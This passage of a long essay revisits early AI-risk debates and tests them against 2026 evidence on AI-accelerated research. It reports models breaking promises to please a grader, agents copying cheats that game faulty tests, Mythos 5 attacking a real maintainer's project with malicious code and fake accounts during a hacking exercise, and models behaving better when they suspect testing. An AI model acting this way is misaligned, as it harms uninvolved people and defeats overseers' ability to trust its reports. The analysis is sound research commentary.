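Szabo's other argument has held up better. He had worked with programs that learn by trial and error, and found that they were only as good as the simulation they practised in. In about twenty years of work on genetic programming, which breeds programs by selection, John Koza had produced about twenty useful inventions. Most were electronic circuits, because circuits are easy to simulate. Attempts to breed better breeding programs had failed, because the only way to find out how well one would do was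 to run it. Szabo predicted much greater progress in areas that a computer can simulate than elsewhere. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but programming is also the skill an AI needs to improve AI.

Littman gave a human-level machine only a 1% chance of becoming vastly superhuman within five years, for a related reason. He did not think a machine could speed up its intelligence by introspection, because intelligence involves "experimenting with the world and seeing what works". Five years would at least allow time for some experiments. A LessWrong reader found the answer surprising, since such a machine would have its own blueprint and more computing power than any person.

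Littman's point about the length of a round applies strongly to a machine trying to cure a disease or build a factory. It applies less strongly to AI research, where the experiments run on computers. But those experiments still take time, and they use a lot of computing power, which even a brilliant machine cannot get just by thinking.

Goertzel, in the IEET essay, also expected a fairly gradual path to the level at which a hard takeoff might begin. Unlike Littman, he thought rapid improvement could follow, so years of steady progress would confirm only the gradual part of his view.

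### From 2012 to 2026

The current AI boom began in 2012, when a neural network trained on two graphics cards at the University of Toronto easily won an image-recognition contest. Progress since then has come largely from giving neural networks more computing power and data, and from better designs and training methods. No program suddenly went from weak to superhuman by rewriting its own code. Several companies contributed to the progress, and each generation of models improved on the last by an amount that people could see and test.

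Yudkowsky's aside about the $100 million demonstration describes these years better than his nuclear pile analogy does. Promising systems attracted money, which bought the computers needed to produce more promising ones. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. This is also a feedback loop, but it depends on customers, investors and chip factories, much as Hanson would have expected.

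By 2026 AI was also writing most of the code at the leading companies. That alone is little evidence of how fast they improve their models. Researchers also have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to finish and work out what the results mean. Writing code faster may not help much if code was never the main obstacle.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, sharply revised its views on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed, and even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

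Their estimate rests on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

- Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
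- Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4.
- METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone gives a speed-up of about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

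The 80% figure is the weakest of these, because METR calls it substantially uncertain and outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind it. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, and nobody knows how closely progress on them tracks progress on messier work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of released models alone could reflect a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change of pace. That explanation is much harder to defend when the models Anthropic had not released are included. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report rapid gains in public models as well, and warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

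Anthropic's own estimate was slightly lower. In August it reported publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. A factor of 2 matters because the company's safety policy uses it to define "dramatic" acceleration.

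In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from a doubling of overall progress, which implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment.

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
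2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must go up by a factor of between 2² and 3², or 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still, perhaps 10 times as much as before.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. This is strikingly close to Cotra's figure but does not strongly confirm it. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey, partly because people answer such questions unreliably. Cotra's figure depends on a simple model, and a different balance between labour and experiments would change it a lot.

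If Cotra is roughly right, the sceptics were correct that research has steeply diminishing returns. Ten times the labour has produced only twice the progress, because ideas get harder to find and experiments need computers. But diminishing returns to labour do not stop the loop if AI keeps multiplying the labour. In the growth equation, a speed-up that stays at 1.7 raises *c* only once. An explosion needs the speed-up to keep rising as the models improve. Lifland and colleagues also used an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is what a believer in an explosion would predict, but two uncertain estimates from one company don't establish a trend.

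Yudkowsky was right that AI would take part in its own improvement and that the effect could be large. He also had a stronger case than those who thought the field's slow past guaranteed a slow future, since even forecasters who expected an intelligence explosion underestimated how soon AI would speed up research. So far, he has been wrong about what self-improvement would look like. It involves large companies with thousands of staff and enormous computing bills, and it has taken a year to show up clearly in the measurements. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

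Hanson's picture of growth spread across an economy fits the years since 2012 well, but it fits 2026 less well. Anthropic now resembles UberTool in using its best models to improve its next ones before anyone outside has them. Unlike UberTool, it sells its products along the way and has rivals a few months behind. Whether those rivals keep up depends on how much they can copy, and companies now guard their methods closely. Goertzel's idea of a gradual approach to a possible takeoff fits the record so far at least as well as either man's view, though his forecast of what comes next is untested.

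The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If they are right, Littman's 1% estimate for five years was far too low, although the change would still take months rather than the hours or days that Kruel also asked about. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

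Outsiders can do little to check that. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, because it could help other developers. Anyone trying to estimate *r* would need those estimates and details.

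## Would an AI that understands people still pursue the wrong goal?

An AI that improves quickly is dangerous only if it has a bad goal. Many readers in the 2000s thought it would not keep a bad goal for long, because a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to work out what its makers had meant. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued about this with Yudkowsky in June 2006, in emails that both men copied to several mailing lists. Hibbard had more at stake than most critics, because Yudkowsky had used one of his proposals as an example of how an AI could destroy the world.

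### Smiling faces and cloudy days

Hibbard had published the proposal in a computer graphics journal in 2001. He thought rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics were hopelessly ambiguous, and wanted to protect people by giving machines the right motives. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build that ability permanently into more intelligent machines as the source of their reward. These machines would learn to do whatever made people happy, and Hibbard described their attitude towards people as love.

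Yudkowsky's chapter presented this as a technical failure, in which a program runs as written but doesn't do what its author thinks it does. A network that can tell smiling faces from frowning ones might also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. A superintelligence rewarded by this network might then fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

The chapter's evidence was a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified all the remaining photos correctly. The Pentagon then tried it on its own photos, and it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing it on the held-back photos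 had not revealed the problem, because they had the same flaw.

Yudkowsky admitted in a note that the story might be apocryphal, because he could not find a first-hand report. Better examples have turned up since. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that was supposed to detect pneumonia but learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Another program, which played a video game, learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward.

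Hibbard (2006) raised three objections to Yudkowsky's chapter in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email of 5 June. He said that he had never suggested using networks like the army's, and that he had replaced his 2001 plan with a better one in 2004. His main point was that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a machine that recognised human expressions more accurately than people do, and that a tiny picture would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page he wrote for the chapter's readers, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. He argued that the scenario required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one.

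### Telling things apart and wanting them

Yudkowsky (2006) answered on 6 June that even a neural network the size of a galaxy would have learned to recognize the weather if the army had trained it on the same photos. Its answer seems foolish only to someone who knows what the researchers wanted. He wrote that the AI doesn't get to review its code and reject it if the code does the wrong thing, because the AI *is* the code. It will pursue the goal it already has, using whatever it later comes to understand.

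Hibbard then asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. Yudkowsky (2006) replied on 12 June that he meant friendliness. He conceded that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a smiling human, as could an ordinary neural network. The question, he said, was whether it would sort them into wanted and unwanted things the way Hibbard hoped.

He illustrated this with two lists. In the first, the programmers mark three smiles as good and twelve other things, mostly dogs and cats, as bad. In the second, the AI meets 18 new things, including two smiles and three smiley faces. Hibbard wants it to accept only the two smiles, but a rule that accepts all five also fits the first list. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to divide 18 things into good and bad, and the first list doesn't logically exclude any of them. The AI will settle on one because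 its learning method favours some rules over others. Programmers who don't understand how the method does this cannot know which rule they have taught.

Hibbard (2006) replied three days later that people face the same problem and still agree almost unanimously on what a human is, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to do so. His 2004 design applied this idea in two layers. The first would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when humans agreed with it. The second would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for the happiness the first layer recognised. The first layer would never stop learning, so people could keep correcting it as the world changed. Yudkowsky thought a reward for agreement could go wrong in the same way. Instead of smiley faces, the machine might make tiny molecular speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!"

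The two men conflated the question of whether a machine can represent what people mean by happiness with the question of whether that representation determines what the machine does. Hibbard was right about the first question, and Yudkowsky had said so by 12 June. Hibbard's answer to the second works only if a machine rewarded for agreement ends up pursuing what people agree on rather than just signs of agreement. Neither man could settle that by argument. Hibbard claimed only that his newer design was "more likely" to be friendly, and thought nobody could do better.

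Yudkowsky's remark that the AI is the code is a good answer to anyone who expects an AI's understanding to correct a bad goal automatically. It doesn't show that understanding can never guide the goal, because programmers could try to write a goal that refers to what they meant. Programmers have an old joke about a "Do What I Mean" instruction, and Yudkowsky allowed in his chapter that one might be possible, but it would be hard to get right. If the programmers defined "what I mean" as whatever left them most satisfied with the code, a superintelligence might rewrite their brains until they were satisfied.

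The philosopher Colin Allen criticised the chapter on other grounds when a version of it appeared in a 2012 book. He thought the warnings about choosing the wrong target or trusting a system outside the conditions of its tests were correct but unhelpful, like the stockbroker's advice to "buy low, sell high". He had first heard the tank story more than 25 years earlier. He also complained that Yudkowsky jumped straight from a weak system to a superhuman one, and argued that the risks depended on how engineers got from one to the other. A machine that reasons from explicit rules might fail in different ways from one that learns its behaviour.

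Allen was right that the way engineers built AI mattered. They built today's AI by training neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing, a method neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky discussed in 2006.

### What language models changed

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. To turn one into a useful assistant, companies ask people to rate its answers, then train a second network to predict the ratings. They use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give answers that the second network rates highly. This method is very similar to Hibbard's 2001 plan. Companies also reward models for results that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests.

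The resulting models describe human values well. If asked to get an elderly mother out of a burning building, as in Yudkowsky's essay about wishes, they will not propose blowing up the gas main to throw her out. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who wrote on LessWrong, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the former Singularity Institute) more optimistic. His example was GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

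Barnett said the Institute had described two tasks as hard: specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and making a machine pursue it. He said GPT-4 had come close to completing the first, because a programmer could describe an outcome to it and ask how good that outcome was. Many readers thought he was claiming more, but he did not say that the Institute had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cared about human values.

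He had some evidence that the Institute used to worry about the first task. Besides the essay about wishes, he cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, who worked there. Soares described the scene in the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional portrayals of AI go.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because getting anything into an AI's preferences is difficult and unreliable, and more so when the thing is complicated. He had told Hibbard much the same in the 2006 emails, which supports his account of his earlier views.

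The two sides also disagreed about whether a good description of human values was useful. A reader summed up Barnett's position by saying that a short piece of code could now tell a machine to call GPT and ask it what is good. Someone replied that equally short code could dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up, and nobody thought that would solve the problem. Other readers considered this a bad comparison because a stranger on the phone is slower than the machine and knows nothing about the decision it has to make, while a language model can be part of the machine and have access to everything the machine knows.

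Barnett and his supporters had a better case on timing. One of them wrote that Yudkowsky had expected AI to grasp human concepts only around the time it became superintelligent. Another comment quoted an old remark, which readers took to be Yudkowsky's, that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If he believed that, he was badly wrong. A colleague of Yudkowsky's admitted that neither of them had expected models to handle language so well so early.

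Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a young AI would never learn to reject a galaxy of smiley faces, because it would be too weak to make one and so nobody would have occasion to correct it. Today a developer can describe such a galaxy to a model that has no means of building it, and correct the model if it approves. The example no longer works as a prediction of what a machine will fail to understand, though it could still describe a machine that understands what people want and acts on something else.

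One reader asked how anybody knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and had none of its own. Another reader, Vojta Kovařík, thought current models did care about people's preferences. He said the problem had always been to make powerful AI care *robustly*, so that it had no competing goals and still behaved well in new situations and under much more pressure. Researchers can test Kovařík's version of the question.

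### Pleasing the grader

During training, an automated grader scores a model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims to do what they intend will behave the same way as one that aims only for a high score. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed.

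They could have put the grader's wishes in the instructions, but a capable model might not believe them or might suspect a test. Instead they made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader liked a certain behaviour and OpenAI's leadership liked the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If *R* is how often a copy shows the behaviour, then

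gap = *R*(grader likes it, leadership does not) − *R*(leadership likes it, grader does not)

and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

An earlier attempt failed because it used documents about only one authority at a time. When a model learned that European law required a certain style of code, it inferred that OpenAI's leadership wanted that style too. Using documents in which two authorities disagreed removed the ambiguity. The team also tested the method on models it had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom the model was trained to please every time.

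They then applied it to two snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, from early and late in a training run that aimed at ability and included no safety training. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise this often:

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
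| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that finishing is rewarded roughly doubles the odds of a broken promise in the early snapshot and multiplies them by about 68 in the late one.

This experiment comes close to separating Hibbard's question from Yudkowsky's. The late snapshot had learned about the grader and the leadership's wishes from the same documents. It sometimes acknowledged the conflict between them in its written reasoning, but usually followed the grader anyway. Yudkowsky had warned that reward might teach a machine to pursue something other than what its trainers intended, and here that happened without any misunderstanding. But the 9% figure shows that the model mostly kept its promise when it believed honesty would score well, so people who control the grader have a good deal of control over such a model, at least while it thinks it is being graded.

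The result is limited because OpenAI never released these snapshots, o3 itself dates from 2025, and the tests covered mainly programming. Siding with the grader became more common during training on only some tasks. Newer models may also be harder to measure, since GPT-5.5 recognised one of these contrasts as a test and wrote its code the way users were supposed to prefer.

### Cheating in company

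Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that AI agents pick it up from one another. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code designed only to pass the faulty test.

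Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's work. In these teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some agents cheated without seeing an example. When agents working alone were told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that was not told this.

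Hibbard could explain some of this as a mistake about what people want. An agent that sees a cheat accepted may conclude that nobody takes the rule seriously, and agents often wrote that they copied the cheat because it had been accepted. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, which is still high. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Those agents had a clear rule and a clear verdict, and most likely the rejected code had shown them how to pass.

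Unlike Yudkowsky's smiley-face maximiser, which would have kept pursuing its goal, the agents did not behave as though they had a fixed goal of cheating. One warning from an honest teammate cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

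The figures don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one bad test.

### An attack the model could call harmful

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, encountered a more serious case in July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. The model had internet access and ran without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press that person to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

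During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as characters in the exercise. If it believed this, it had misunderstood its situation, and a better-informed model would have stopped. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation for AISI. They recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation and made up to 16 edits to the model's summary of its work so far. The edits suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

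After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits in place. When a section telling it not to attack was added to the summary, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But the size of this gap between what models said and did depends on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

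Järviniemi and colleagues also read the models' reasoning. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit thought about harm. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model. For instance, it decided that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers keep such instructions in their projects too.

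A model that was simply confused should sometimes mistake a simulated target for a real one. The investigators suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. Part of the pattern has a more innocent explanation, since most people and companies in a hacking exercise really are simulated and a model might reasonably lean toward assuming so. But this doesn't explain why the model attacked in conditions where it said, when asked, that the victim was real.

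Hibbard expected a powerful machine to be able to tell a picture from a person. Mythos 5 often wrongly said that the maintainer was simulated, but once it had enough evidence it usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. That judgement did not reliably govern what it did in the middle of a long and difficult task, which supports Yudkowsky's central point against Hibbard. The behaviour is much weaker evidence for the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind, which pursues one mistaken goal consistently and forever, because Mythos 5 was trying to finish the exercise people had given it, and the instruction not to attack stopped it from attacking most of the time.

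### Whether newer models are better

Some newer models have done much better on these tests. Of the seven models, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. In Vaid's experiments, it saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them, whereas every OpenAI model in the study became more likely to cheat.

It is harder to say why Opus 5.5 held back. Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have done so partly because it more often suspected that somebody was testing its alignment. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for its behaviour to be informative. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The difference matters because a model that behaves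 well when it thinks it is being watched may just be pleasing a grader.

Progress has also been uneven. Vaid mentions other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Højmark and colleagues note that METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

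Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat a model's bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has correctly said that its surroundings are simulated. Some models also say they are in a simulation when they are doing real work.

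## Would advanced AI be a tool or an agent, and would it resist people?

Mythos 5 could attack a stranger's software project because its testers had connected it to the internet and let it act without asking for approval. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky argued that powerful AI need not act on its own. His second objection to the Singularity Institute was that it had neglected the difference between a tool, which computes and displays options, and an agent, which picks one and carries it out.

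Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It considers many routes, scores each one on things like distance and likely traffic, and shows him the best. If he dislikes it, he changes the settings and looks at another. He granted that the program, like anything else, could be described with a utility function, but argued that it doesn't act to maximize any single quantity and so has no reason to trick him into taking its route.

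He wrote out the instructions for both kinds of program, where *P* is the quantity to maximise and *D* is the data the program already has:

| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate which action would maximise *P*, given *D* | Calculate which action would maximise *P*, given *D* |
| 2 | Show the user that action, its likely effects and other actions that score well | Carry out that action |

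The parcel robot example shows the effect of the second step. When mud counts as a nuisance, the short cut across the garden scores 7 and the road scores 6. An agent would drive through the garden because that route scores higher, while a tool would display both routes and let the owner, who likes the flowers, choose the road.

Karnofsky thought that almost all software kept the two steps separate. Even Watson, which spoke its answers on *Jeopardy!*, could list its best candidates with a score for each. Programmers could write the first step and leave out the instruction to act. He concluded that a tool-AGI was possible and "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

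The Institute had already discussed "oracles", AIs that only answer questions, but Karnofsky said his tool was different. The Institute's oracle was either a hostile machine locked in a box or one carefully designed to want to be helpful. Karnofsky's tool would not want anything. It might misunderstand a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive people deliberately. He thought people could also use it to study Friendly AI, by giving it a proposed utility function and reading what an agent with that function would do.

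He also complained, fairly, that Omohundro's 2008 paper assumed an agent in its definition of AI. Omohundro told the Memphis workshop that by an intelligent system he meant one that takes actions in the world to accomplish a goal. His argument for the basic drives therefore describes what an agent would do once somebody builds one, but doesn't show that anybody has to build one.

Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier blog post that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what to learn and pick one answer from all the possible ones. Karnofsky found this argument vague, since Google Maps also picks one answer out of many without anyone worrying about its goals.

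### A loop around a predictor

Karnofsky had tried the idea out on Jaan Tallinn in 2011, in emails after their phone call. He sketched a "Google Maps AGI" in a few lines of code. The program works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every action on a fixed list, scores each outcome and reports the action that scores best. Only the prediction step would need abilities beyond those of people and computers at the time.

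The predicting part worried Tallinn. He asked what such a machine would do with a very hard question, and how its designers could be sure that answering it would have no harmful side effects. It might behave like Bostrom's calculator. Karnofsky replied that his program would use the data and hardware it already had and would have no authority to obtain more.

Tallinn's better argument was that someone could turn the tool into an agent just by writing a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the best action and carries it out. In the example Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed, the master program queries the predictor for which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. The combined system would pursue that goal intelligently, even though the predictor has no goal and the master program isn't intelligent.

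Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would "probably though not definitely" be trivial, but he doubted that people would want to. He gave the example of Google Maps, which doesn't drive your car unless you connect it to the controls. He called doing so "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", though Google had announced seven months earlier that it was testing self-driving cars.

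Karnofsky's second answer has held up better. A greedy person with a strong predictor would not need the loop, because they could ask how to build superweapons and follow the instructions themselves. Such a person would be very reluctant to let the machine act on its own. Karnofsky inferred that the danger came from the user, and that research on friendly goals would not reduce it. Tallinn accepted that misuse made the tool unsafe, but he thought the Institute's work could still help by making it more likely that the people who developed such a system cared about safety.

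Neither man believed that a very powerful tool would be harmless. Karnofsky thought such a tool would be safe if its user meant well and let other people check how they used it. By 2012 he was claiming that tools are dangerous, but much less so than agents.

### What the display leaves out

The Institute published two replies. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) argued that a tool AI is simple to describe in English but not to program. Karnofsky's code checks every possible action, which no real program can do. Even for a Rubik's Cube, mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and computer scientists took another 15 to write a program that solves any position in at most 20. A machine that answers questions about the whole world will find a good plan but never the best one, and the plan it finds will depend on its search method as well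 as the user's request.

People would also have trouble understanding the plan. Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of positions. If a machine recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could confirm by hand that the protein would fold as promised. Designers would want the machine to explain itself, and then they would have to decide what makes an explanation good. Yudkowsky went through three possibilities:

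- Suppose accurate predictions score well. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the cure cost nothing, and the prediction was right.
- Suppose good outcomes score well. The machine may then tell the user something false that leads to an outcome it rates highly.
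- Suppose the user's happiness scores well. The machine may talk the user into taking drugs.

Karnofsky replied in the comments that the explanation need not be optimized for any goal, since a fixed procedure could print the plan and answer questions about its effects. He made this precise with AIXI, the theoretical model that Shane Legg had studied. People would compute AIXI's best policy, read it, adjust the utility function if the policy looked destructive, and try again. They would automate more of the process only after the policies had repeatedly come out safe.

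Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not be used in this way, because it predicts only its own stream of input. Nobody would know what its internal programs referred to, so it could print nothing readable. He added that even a readable machine has to select which effects to report. Two plans might both get a grandmother out of a burning house, though one destroys her music collection. If the machine has no information that people value music, it may leave out this loss, and it would never finish listing every effect. Likewise, the owner of the parcel robot could save the flowers only if the display showed them.

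Karnofsky responded that programmers had been solving such problems for years. He said Google Maps doesn't think like a person either, yet its map shows users what they need to know. Yudkowsky distrusted the comparison. His counterexample was the program that won the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it could hardly have explained a recommendation. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good displays for explaining recommendations, and said he might look into it.

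Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were both partly right about later language models. These models explain their plans in fluent English, and their answers reflect the fact that people value music collections. But the same network produces both the plan and the explanation, whereas Karnofsky described a fixed procedure for printing explanations. Companies train that network to give answers people rate highly, so the designers had to choose what a good explanation is, as Yudkowsky said they would. The explanations can also omit what matters most, as when models attacked real people without any explicit reasoning about harm.

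Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, added that a safe tool would need the same specialists as a safe agent. Yudkowsky had compared the two jobs to selling more oranges and selling more bananas. The argument is a reasonable defence of studying AI safety and weakens Karnofsky's claim that tools would make the Institute's research pointless, but it has no bearing on whether people would build tools or agents.

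### The pressure to stop asking

Yudkowsky observed that most software already acts without waiting for human approval. A car applies stability control without first displaying a suggestion, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. In his view, Karnofsky had mainly noticed programs that display information because those are the ones people see. Yudkowsky also listed well-known thinkers, from I. J. Good to Vernor Vinge, who had considered the dangers of AI without proposing tools as the solution. A reader countered that Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, both prominent in AI, thought tools were the most likely approach.

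Several readers thought competition was a stronger argument than any of Yudkowsky's technical ones. They argued that even if one team built a safe tool, another would soon build an agent, because agents get more done. Tallinn had similarly predicted in 2011 that rival groups would try to reduce the time their machines spent waiting for a human.

One reader calculated that if a person's checking takes up a tenth of a job, even an infinitely fast AI can make the job only ten times as fast, unless people cut back the checking. As a test, the same reader proposed seeing whether drones would, within about a decade, carry out by themselves the missions that pilots then flew by remote control. In 2021 a panel of experts told the United Nations Security Council that drones in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator, though the panel did not establish that they had killed anyone that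 way.

The essayist Gwern developed the argument at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) quotes the central claim, that AIs limited to computing and advising will be "less intelligent, efficient, and economically valuable" than more autonomous ones. The economic part is easy to accept. The claim about intelligence also has some plausibility, since a program that can run its own code, rather than only suggest it, can test whether the code works. Gwern also doubted that tools would stay harmless, because a machine built to answer questions well might steer its users towards easy ones, or change the world to make it easier to predict.

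Karnofsky had anticipated the argument from competition and replied that it would not help the Institute. He considered it conventional wisdom that nobody should let a computer act in the world until they are very sure it will do its job properly. He argued that a programmer who ignored this in a race for power would also ignore Friendliness theory, since using it would slow the project down. He thought the right response would be security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents.

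This reply concedes a lot, because someone who expects a race for power can no longer expect tools to be the normal form of AGI. It also assumes that only reckless people would build agents, but the companies that publish the most AI safety research sell agents too, and use some of that research to train them.

### From answers to actions, 2022 to 2026

At first, events supported Karnofsky's view. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it only answered questions. By early 2023, language models could discuss almost any subject but were very bad at carrying out plans. Someone who believed that a machine must pursue goals in the world to become generally capable would not have predicted this.

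Tallinn's master program arrived within months, when the programmer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT in March 2023. It repeatedly prompted GPT-4 for the next step towards a goal and then carried out that step. Someone soon gave a copy the goal of destroying humanity, and it searched the web for nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter. Nothing came of this, because GPT-4 lost track of any long task.

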